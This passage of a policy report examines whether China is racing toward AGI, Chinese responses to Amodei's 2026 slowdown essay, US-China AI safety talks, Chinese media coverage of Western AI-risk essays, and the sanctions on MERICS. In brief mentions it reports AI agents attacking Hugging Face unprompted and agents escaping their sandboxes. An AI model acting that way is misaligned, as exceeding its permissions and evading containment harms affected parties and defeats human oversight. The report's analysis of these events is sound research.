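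Other executives disagree. Baidu's Robin Li said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Qian quotes Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, who thinks China should use AI on practical problems and leave the philosophical ones to the Americans.

Founders say such things partly to attract investors and staff, so a long private talk by one of them is more informative than another slogan. Liang spoke privately to investors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, and a 42-page transcript spread through Chinese chat groups in July.

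虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reprinted the transcript, warned that software had transcribed the recording without separating the speakers, that AI had then edited the text, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, looked for the original audio and found none in public. However, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for the newspaper National Business Daily that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. 姚 also mentions a Bloomberg report from that May in which anonymous sources described Liang restating the goal of AGI to investors. The gist of the transcript is probably reliable, but a particular number or phrase may not be.

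In the version that 李 and 温 published, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and that its products are by-products. He describes progress as a staircase on which models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026. The next step is to keep learning after training ends, which nobody yet knows how to achieve. A model that could do that might be able to do almost everything people do, including research, and to build its own successor. Robots come after that. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 of Liang's remarks by the Chinese media account "elsewhere", reports that he also said the next model's first job would be to help DeepSeek's own developers, and that he called this the fastest way to AGI.

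Liang was raising money at the time, which is a good reason to discount grand visions. But he also told the investors that DeepSeek was a long way from focusing fully on making money, and that it priced its models to recover its hardware costs in ten months, although it could charge more. Someone who only wanted to please investors would probably have left that out. Liang had also named AGI as the goal in a 2024 interview, before DeepSeek was famous.

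Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson he was "an outlier" because he thinks Chinese companies besides DeepSeek are more serious about AGI and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better ones, than is usually assumed. He cited Moonshot's stated goals and the earnings calls on which other laboratories talk about trying to unleash RSI. Earnings calls are aimed at shareholders, so they have the same weakness as the founders' slogans, though listed companies have to be a little more careful about what they promise.

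Chorzempa added that these companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first and hope to use the results.

Qian agrees that many Chinese researchers want AGI but found that they often expect to reach it by a different route. In the usual American account, AI learns to write code and do research, then improves itself in a data centre. Many of the Chinese scientists and executives whom Qian read think a machine has to learn from the physical world. They would start with a model that understands images as well as text, teach it to predict what its actions will do, put it in a robot, and feed the results back into training. Andrew Yao, a leader of CnAISDA, considers robots crucial for teaching AI to understand the physical world. So does Zheng Nanning, the computer vision specialist who lectured to the Politburo in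 April 2025. Qian interprets Zheng's interest in machines that see and move as an interest in AGI.

This route would be slower than the American one, but it suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Liang does not seem to believe in it. In the remarks that elsewhere collected, he says that "world models", which predict how the physical world will respond, have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. His staircase puts self-improvement before robots, an order that would be familiar at OpenAI. Qian acknowledges that DeepSeek has no clear interest in robots and that Chinese researchers have no single plan. Still, the laboratory best known for wanting AGI is an exception, which is a problem for any general account of Chinese thinking.

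Qian's warning about vocabulary is more important. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its AI system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. People in Silicon Valley would describe both as steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. The institute described its work in the language of the government's AI+ targets. Chinese researchers have an obvious reason to do this, because it is easier to get public money for a national programme than for AI that might replace the people funding it.

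Searching official papers and company reports for the word "AGI" will therefore miss some relevant research. This weakens Transformer's argument, which relies on the AI+ plan not mentioning AGI. But it still doesn't support the commission's claim, because automating code is useful to a software company whatever it thinks about AGI.

### What the chips allow

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission that had called for the Manhattan Project, compares the two countries' spending and computing power. The table adds figures from Chan's testimony and from ChinaTalk.

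| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2025 | At least $350 billion (four companies) | Less than $40 billion (five companies) | Luong |
| Plans announced by April 2026 | $650 billion in 2026 alone (four companies) | More than $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) | Brookings |
| Largest funding announcements of early 2025 | Stargate: $100 billion a year intended | Bank of China: about $28 billion a year | ChinaTalk |
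| Value of AI start-ups, early 2025 | OpenAI $300 billion; Anthropic $61.5 billion | None above $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek | ChinaTalk |
| Computing used to train a leading model, 2025 | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations | Luong |

The gap between American and Chinese spending is large in every comparison, but its exact size is uncertain. Luong's main figures put American capital spending in 2025 at about nine times China's. A footnote gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, which would cut the ratio to less than four. The two estimates for China may not count the same companies or kinds of spending. The Bank of China money also covers the whole AI industry, including robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft, while Stargate is for data centres.

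Low spending could mean that Chinese companies do not believe in AGI, or that they cannot buy what they need to build it. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". One of ChinaTalk's two characters, the Believer, says that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if they had the chips. The other, the Skeptic, answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small sites and left a lot of them underused. The Skeptic thinks China lacked an investor who believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together.

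The Skeptic's answer was a good one in early 2025, but Liang's remarks are now evidence against it, at least for DeepSeek. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans, and was trying to catch up with a twentieth of their computing power. He told the investors that larger models work better, and that DeepSeek had not found out how far this goes because it had run out of chips. Since Liang wants AGI and believes in scale, DeepSeek is plainly training on so few chips because it lacks more, not because it prefers to.

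Liang also said that Chinese-made chips were now good enough to use and that the bottleneck was making enough of them. Chan had told Congress much the same thing a month before the investor meeting. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned 500,000. Observers can settle Luong's question by watching how Chinese companies use the new chips. If they build a few very large clusters for training, a shortage of chips was holding them back, but if the chips go to hospitals, car factories and customer service, the AI+ plan fairly described what they wanted.

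### Who has changed their mind

In 2025, it was close to a consensus among China specialists that China was not racing to AGI, but Thompson found that this view was weakening by September 2026. His reasons included Liang's leaked remarks and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without people. He also listed reasons for caution, including China's shortage of computing power.

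Qian writes that many people who followed the subject were once somewhat relieved because Beijing seemed to regard AI as an economic tool, but that this relief is now harder to justify. The new evidence was the wording of the Five-Year Plan and the number of Chinese scientists who see self-improvement as a path to AGI. Qian's post is also a sign that ChinaTalk's coverage has shifted, though a guest essay doesn't necessarily represent the newsletter's position. In 2025, ChinaTalk said it would change its assessment if the government or big investors radically centralised resources, or if the tone of their public statements changed. The tone has shifted a little, but according to Transformer, that centralisation had not happened by spring 2026.

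The commission has moved in the opposite direction, at least on paper. Luong's paper distinguishes AGI from what it calls China's "general AI", which is about raising productivity in factories and other industries. It cites a 2022 CSET paper to support the distinction, so the work of a China-watching group had reached the commission's staff by March 2026. The commissioners may not agree. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack", a phrase that covers everything from chips to finished models. The AI recommendations summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) cover security checks on Chinese open models and conditions on chip exports, neither of which depends on anyone in Beijing wanting AGI.

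Jeffrey Ding's position has not changed much. In January 2026, in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Ding complained that the American case for chip controls rested on a sprint to superintelligence that was "always two years away from being two years away", citing a well-known group of forecasters that had just moved its median date to 2034. Some forecasters have since shortened their timelines again. These forecasts concern the technology and are not evidence of whether Beijing is trying to build AGI.

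### What each camp concludes

A hawk can accept nearly all of the evidence about the leadership and still want to keep the American lead. Chan's position is close to this. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, but in the same testimony he called export controls critical to national security and said that America must keep an edge in its best models. He thought the controls slow China in the short run but may speed up its chip industry later, and he wanted Washington to put more of its effort into energy, open models and research at home. He also favoured common safety protocols with China, so cooperation advocates can cite his testimony too.

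Congressional hawks have begun to argue this way. In November 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into how China obtains AI technology. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026) quotes the investigation's conclusion that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications". Three days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American businesses already depend on cheap Chinese models, and compared them to Huawei's network equipment. The Homeland Security Committee would be just as worried if China cared only about adoption, because adoption is the danger it describes.

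Some hawks also worry about what happens if Beijing changes its mind. Qian quotes Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, who was thankful in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced about AGI but feared that a late start would lead it to take bigger risks. On that view, China's present lack of urgency is a reason to build a lead while doing so is relatively easy.

Cooperation advocates draw the opposite lesson from the same lack of urgency. They argue that if Beijing is not racing, America has less to lose by being careful, and that talk of a race could push China into one. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the White House had published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. One remark at one meeting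 cannot show how much American language affects Chinese policy, but it comes from one of the people cooperation advocates would need as partners.

The case for cooperation is weaker when it comes to the companies. An agreement on AGI would have to restrain DeepSeek, whose founder says AGI is his main goal, and the Party may not be able to force it to comply. Ding points out that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit scheme, and that Chinese companies routinely push back against rules they dislike. Chorzempa's description of Chinese companies as fast followers gives the case for cooperation more support. Companies that rely on American research would find it harder to pull ahead if the Americans slowed down, although they would have a chance to catch up first.

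Sheehan told Thompson he agrees with the hawks that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to press on in case the other does. But he doubted that reaching superintelligence first would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that it would, because China could then disable America's cyber and nuclear forces. According to Sheehan, people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe. If they are right, coming second would be much less dangerous than Bessent fears, even if Beijing were racing. Bessent's argument, if correct, gives hawks reason to want a lead over Liang's 20,000 chips, whatever the Politburo thinks of AGI.

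## Interviews, fieldwork and media surveys: China's reaction to calls for an AI slowdown

In an essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their AI models more slowly. On Monday, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". Derek Thompson had kept hearing that America can't slow down AI because China won't, and the spokesperson's response seemed to confirm that China won't. Some readers concluded that Beijing had rejected any cooperation on AI safety.

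Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) challenged that conclusion in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie article from November. They compared the official replies with Chinese business and technology media, and with what people in Chinese AI policy had told them privately. The official replies were hostile, but much of the wider technology and policy world seemed to doubt the proposal without ruling it out.

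### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. His plan had three steps, and companies would keep training models throughout. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

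In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington for things that Beijing was bound to resent. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and the distillation of American models.

Press reports were unclear about who had replied, and to what. The phrase "Cold War script" came from the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, but Stan's headline attributes it to Beijing. Stan also reports that the commerce ministry replied, while Sheehan and Zhuang name the foreign ministry, as does The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Both ministries may have commented. The News International's headline is about the slowdown, but its first paragraph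 says the ministry was answering Amodei's call for continued restrictions on chips. Anyone reading only the headlines would have thought China had refused to slow down.

Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Amodei was not the first to propose a slowdown. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had said that safety might require one. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but Chinese officials did not respond to them, while they responded to Amodei's essay within two days. The obvious difference is that Amodei had combined the proposal with an attack on the Communist Party and a request for tighter chip controls. The comparison isn't perfect, because by September Xi was about to visit Washington and somebody had asked the spokesperson directly about the essay.

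The state newspapers' editorials support the same explanation. They accused Amodei of wanting to hold Chinese companies back and then use the lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify their spending and keep out smaller competitors. Little of this was about whether AI should advance more slowly. Sheehan and Zhuang write that when someone offers both a policy and an attack, the Party "will invariably focus on the attack, not the proposal".

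The Global Times also published calls for cooperation that week. On the day of the "fearmongering" remark, Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who said that no winner could escape AI's risks and that cooperation was the only way forward. Two days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported both experts' view that the two sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and a call for closer coordination between major economies. These articles were in English and committed Beijing to nothing, so they are weak evidence of what it would agree to, but they are hard to reconcile with a decision to reject all cooperation.

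Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, is better evidence. It warns that models had begun to improve themselves, which was also Amodei's first reason for slowing down. TC260, a committee under the CAC, therefore issued a warning similar to Amodei's in the same month that the foreign ministry called his "fearmongering". The ministry was probably defending China's reputation, which is its job, and had no settled policy on the pace of AI to announce.

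### Rejection and scepticism

Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of the coverage outside the state newspapers, in technology and business media, was fairly factual. Reporters tracked which American executives supported a slowdown and described the different camps. Many of the people who took a position questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work.

The difference between rejection and scepticism matters because a sceptic might accept other terms. A sceptic who distrusts Amodei's motives might listen to a proposal that came without chip controls, or from someone who doesn't compete with Chinese companies. One who thinks a slowdown is unworkable might want a way to check whether rivals had slowed down. Neither change would persuade a government that rejected any slowdown on principle.

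Hawks can reply that both attitudes lead to the same behaviour, since sceptics aren't slowing down either. That is true so far, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that the Chinese technical and policy community is "in no way embracing pacing". Until a government makes an offer without the parts Beijing objected to, it will be hard to tell a sceptic from someone politely refusing.

Sheehan and Zhuang also think the Chinese scepticism resembles reactions in the United States. According to Lee, Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", and Qi cites House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump's remark is better evidence that America has rejected a slowdown than one spokesperson's remark is that China has.

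Their most hopeful finding comes from private conversations, in which some "influential members of China's AI policy community" expressed growing concern about frontier risk and interest in slowing down as one possible response. The article's introduction doesn't name these people or say how many there were. Nobody outside Carnegie can check who said this, how strongly, or in answer to what question, whereas anyone who reads Chinese can look up the editorials and business coverage.

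The conversations change how each camp can use the study, because they suggest that an American negotiator might find partners in Beijing. Without them, the study would show only that Chinese commentators had doubts about an American proposal, which a hawk could easily accept. Readers have to rely on Sheehan's judgement of who is influential. They have some reason to trust it, because he had earlier interviewed advisers who helped draft the rule on recommendation algorithms. But advisers who can influence a rule on couriers' pay may have no say over whether China slows down its best laboratories.

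### From the September summit to December

Official talks soon gave some reason to doubt that Beijing had ruled out cooperation. By 21 September, a week after the "fearmongering" remark, Chinese and American teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi arrived in Washington two days later.

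Cooperation advocates had hoped for more than an exchange of views. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown in their September talks. But before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Lee sees an apparent paradox in an American president siding with Beijing against restraint while both governments agreed to manage risks together.

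The two governments described their agreement in slightly different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

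The American name for the talks is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. It doesn't mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both kept "AI". China spoke warmly of the new talks on 28 September, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

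When the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Singer and colleagues concluded that the two sides had expected to discuss different things. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's discussion think Beijing would again use talks as a pretext to complain about chips.

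This time the American side announced a more technical agenda. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also promised a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

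Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but doesn't make clear what the guardrails are. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a principle Joe Biden and Xi stated in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

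Trump and Xi still disagreed about AI rules, with Trump opposing global regulation and Xi asking for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement on chips. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions around the time of the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce.

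By early December, the two governments had a dialogue, a promised warning channel and a principle about military decisions. It was unclear whether technical experts had met or whether anyone was staffing the channel. The claim that Beijing had rejected every kind of cooperation on safety proved wrong within two weeks, but neither government had agreed to any slowdown. Amodei's follow-up essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation.

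### How Chinese media covered four Western essays

Researchers can also study Chinese opinion through media surveys. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) covers 61 mainland Chinese articles and discussions about four Western essays on advanced AI. A British diplomat on sabbatical collected them and finished in May, so his results show how Chinese media treated such writing before the September dispute.

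| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | An American Manhattan Project for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang) | How states could deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
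| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A race between America and China | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | The risks of powerful AI | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew the most discussion, and those about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner after the front of their car has gone over a cliff. State-affiliated outlets took little interest. A state-owned news site covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

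Duff counted 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's claims. He describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which goes a little beyond what that figure supports, because a journalist who summarises a foreign essay without comment may agree with it, disagree with it, or just need something to publish.

The Chinese sources' omissions are more revealing. All four essays discuss rivalry between the United States and China at length, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of "The Adolescence of Technology" without the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities" in its translation. One popular WeChat account, which called Amodei "gentle and elegant", also ran a timeline of "AI 2027" with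 everything about China removed.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts, because the originals were freely available and some sources did discuss China. They may have been censoring themselves, or assumed their readers cared more about technology than diplomacy. Many Chinese readers therefore read a version of Amodei's argument without the part that later angered the foreign ministry. So the friendly coverage in January and the hostile replies in September were partly reactions to different texts. This supports Sheehan and Zhuang's view that officials were responding to the attack on China. It also means the January coverage can't show how Chinese readers would react to Amodei's full argument.

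Duff concluded that China had no coherent state-led account of transformative AI, which left room for Western ideas. Four months later, the state newspapers had taken a clear position on at least one Western proposal. He also thought that talks between the two countries could skip the basics, because Chinese participants who follow technology would already know the main arguments about risk. That assumption seems reasonable for the people who read these essays. But page views don't show whether an official read them, and a million views is few in a country of 1.4 billion.

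### What three Chinese scientists have said

At a congressional hearing in 2025, Thomas Mahnken, who ran a Washington defence think tank, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks of AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows that there is one by reviewing years of public statements by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. The newsletter chose these three scientists because they are among the most vocal on safety but had received less Western coverage than some others. Their statements therefore can't show what most Chinese scientists think.

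Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the most relevant to the slowdown argument. In 2023, he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In an interview two years later, he still credited the letter, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5, but he also said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, though he doubted that it would happen. Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research.

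Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a 45-degree line. Taken literally, the law would require a laboratory to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind, but Zhou has mostly used it to argue for more safety work.

Zhang, a Tsinghua professor who helped found the field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and at the time he dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons. He has since said that machines smarter than people should face restrictions. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

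A commenter on the post thought Chinese thinking on the subject looked "narrow and shallow", since Logogram had chosen these scientists for having relevant views. The commenter then searched CSET's map of scientific papers and found eight groups of AI safety research in which at least a tenth of the papers came from China. Most were about subjects such as protecting models from malicious inputs. The map was useful because it includes researchers who have never given a speech about superintelligence.

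Other Chinese critics worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with losing control of it. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes journalists, scholars and policy people who think the technology is overhyped, or that local governments are wasting money on it. Some also worry about jobs and safety. An official who thinks AI is overhyped might well cut spending on it, but would see little need for a treaty to slow it down.

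### Who talks to foreign researchers

Private conversations can reveal doubts that nobody would publish, but the people who agree to talk are not a random sample. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused to meet advisers to the US Congress, who had arrived as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. Alvin Wang Graylin did speak to laboratory leaders in Shanghai that month, so not every visitor was refused. Still, a visitor is likely to hear more from professors and think tanks than from the companies that would have to slow down.

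Chinese experts who welcome foreign visitors are more likely to want cooperation. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA back to a small group of scientists who had worried about AI since the late 2010s and took part in foreign summits and open letters. A researcher from Carnegie would naturally contact people like these. Their views may be sincere and even influential, but a visitor who meets several of them could easily overestimate how many such experts there are.

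The foreign researchers are a small group too. Oliver Guest, who wrote the CnAISDA paper with Singer and Karson Elmgren, suggested and supervised Duff's project, and Elmgren and Zilan Qian commented on it. Duff's conclusion about a chance for cooperation is therefore not entirely independent of theirs. These ties don't affect his numbers, which another researcher could check by collecting the articles again.

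Interviews are also limited by what people can safely say. The leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open models. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported the same month that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models and had already discussed the subject with major companies. Graylin suggests that the laboratories didn't know, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restrictions were narrower than they sounded. The leaders may instead have known but preferred not to tell an American visitor.

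Caution can hide support for a slowdown as well as opposition to it. After the foreign ministry had spoken, a government adviser in Beijing who agreed with Amodei would have had good reason not to say so publicly. The interest that Sheehan and Zhuang heard about privately could therefore be more common than published comments suggest. Logogram argues that Chinese experts have considerable freedom before the leadership settles on a view, and that what they choose to discuss then is some guide to what they think.

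Some interviewees also want something from the visitor. Graylin most often heard requests for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. The people asking for this also argue that chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, a claim that would serve their interests whether or not it was true.

Hawks sometimes suspect that Chinese talk of safety is a performance for foreigners. Logogram considers this unlikely for the three scientists, because most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, often in speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. It accepts that some experts may speak about safety to look like farsighted members of a global elite. Its evidence on language and audience is a good answer for public speeches, but it doesn't cover what experts tell foreigners in private.

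Some of the answers were at least unflattering, such as the laboratories' view of safety as compliance, and interviewees trying to please an American would probably not have given them. Graylin concluded that proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to get far in China. His findings differ from Sheehan and Zhuang's, but he was mainly describing laboratories and regulators in July, while they were describing policy advisers in the autumn. Between those dates, AI agents had escaped their sandboxes in both countries.

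Graylin thinks people who doubt Beijing's sincerity are "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because a useful agreement doesn't require trust. His example is the 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, which the American and Soviet navies made while expecting to remain enemies. His contacts, in turn, doubted that the United States would keep its word.

Researchers could make private conversations easier to judge, without exposing anyone, by reporting how many people they spoke to, what kinds of institution those people work for, whether the conversations took place before or after the foreign ministry spoke, and who raised the subject. Graylin reports that several contacts, "unprompted", supported an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That is better evidence than a polite yes to an American's question. Sheehan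 and Zhuang could report the same about a slowdown if their contacts raised it first.

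## MERICS and research without access after Beijing's 2021 sanctions

Sheehan and Zhuang could report what Chinese policy advisers told them privately because such people still talk to Carnegie's researchers. MERICS, the Berlin institute, has had much less chance to hold such conversations since the Chinese government sanctioned it on 22 March 2021. It has kept publishing about Chinese AI, so its work is a rough test of how much a China-watching group loses when its staff can't go to China.

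### What happened on 22 March 2021

That day, EU governments imposed sanctions over human rights abuses in six countries, including China, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council, 22 March 2021* (2021). The Chinese targets were four people and one organisation connected to the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang (Parry, *Chinese counter-sanctions on EU targets*, European Parliament research service, 2021). The EU froze their assets and banned the four from travelling to Europe. Britain, the United States and Canada announced similar measures at the same time.

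China retaliated the same day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) accused ten people and four institutions of harming China's interests and spreading "lies and disinformation". Eight were politicians, five from the European Parliament and three from national parliaments. The other two were the scholars Adrian Zenz, who had written many articles about the detention camps, and Björn Jerdén, the director of Sweden's national China centre. The institutions were two EU committees, the Alliance of Democracies, which is a Danish foundation, and MERICS.

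The ministry barred the listed people and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. It also restricted them and their associated companies and institutions from doing business with China. It did not say how the entry ban applied to employees of a listed institution, but Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) reported that MERICS's scholars could no longer visit. The institute had more than 30 analysts. Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, told Quartz that "a lot of this is gesture politics", since China could already refuse a visa to any MERICS researcher it disliked.

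Some of the targets had expected sanctions. Reinhard Bütikofer, who chaired the European Parliament's China delegation, had read an editorial in a Chinese outlet that named him as a candidate. The inclusion of MERICS was more surprising. Quartz described it as a middle-of-the-road institute, roughly Europe's version of the Aspen Institute, and Tsang thought the choice was "pretty hard to justify". Thorsten Benner, who directs another Berlin think tank, the Global Public Policy Institute, told Times Higher Education that targeting a whole research institute was "something entirely new".

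MERICS had received some warning, however. In March 2017, the Global Times accused it of politicising China research, and the newspaper later took credit for a drop in the institute's "negative" coverage, according to the China Media Project. Benner was defending a former partner, since his institute and MERICS had written a critical report together on Chinese influence in Europe.

The Global Times claimed that China sanctioned MERICS because it had colluded with "anti-China forces" since its founding and because it was the largest China research centre in Europe. The newspaper added that if MERICS lost its ties to China, "its research channel will hardly be sustainable". Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst with posts at two Chinese institutes, quotes the newspaper in *China's sanctions on Western think tanks*, published in Pearls and Irritations. The foreign ministry never gave this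 explanation, but Valencia notes that the Global Times often reflects official thinking.

### Whether the sanctions are still in force

MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and promised to continue its "fact-based analysis" and look for opportunities for dialogue. The directors of other European institutes defended it in a joint statement, which the German foreign policy institute SWP published. They warned that the sanctions would damage their own ability to provide well-informed analysis.

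Lo reports in *China’s olive branch to sanctioned German think tank ‘poorly timed’* that a former Chinese ambassador met MERICS representatives in November 2021. People briefed on the meeting thought Beijing wanted to step back from the sanctions on the institute. But the EU was renewing its own sanctions at the time, and the attempt failed. Neither MERICS nor the Chinese embassy confirmed the meeting.

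Beijing lifted its sanctions on politicians first. In April 2025, it lifted those on sitting members of the European Parliament and on the Parliament's committees, as the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* announced. The EU kept its sanctions on the Xinjiang officials, according to ThePrint's *EU refuses to lift sanctions on Chinese officials*. In May, Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) named MERICS as one of the organisations still affected. Bütikofer, who had already left the Parliament, was not cleared until July. Fakti's *China lifts sanctions against German politician* (2025) reported that China's sanctions on several EU-based organisations were still in place at that point.

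Beijing does not appear to have announced any relief for MERICS since, so the sanctions were probably still in force in December 2026. Relations with the Parliament have recovered enough for eight members of its foreign affairs committee to visit Beijing and Shanghai in July 2026, according to the EEAS's *European Parliament Foreign Affairs Committee delegation concludes mission to China*. Beijing's approach, which Bütikofer called arbitrary, looks less so if the aim was to get something from Europe, because an investment agreement needs the Parliament's consent and MERICS has no vote on one.

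### How MERICS studies Chinese AI from Berlin

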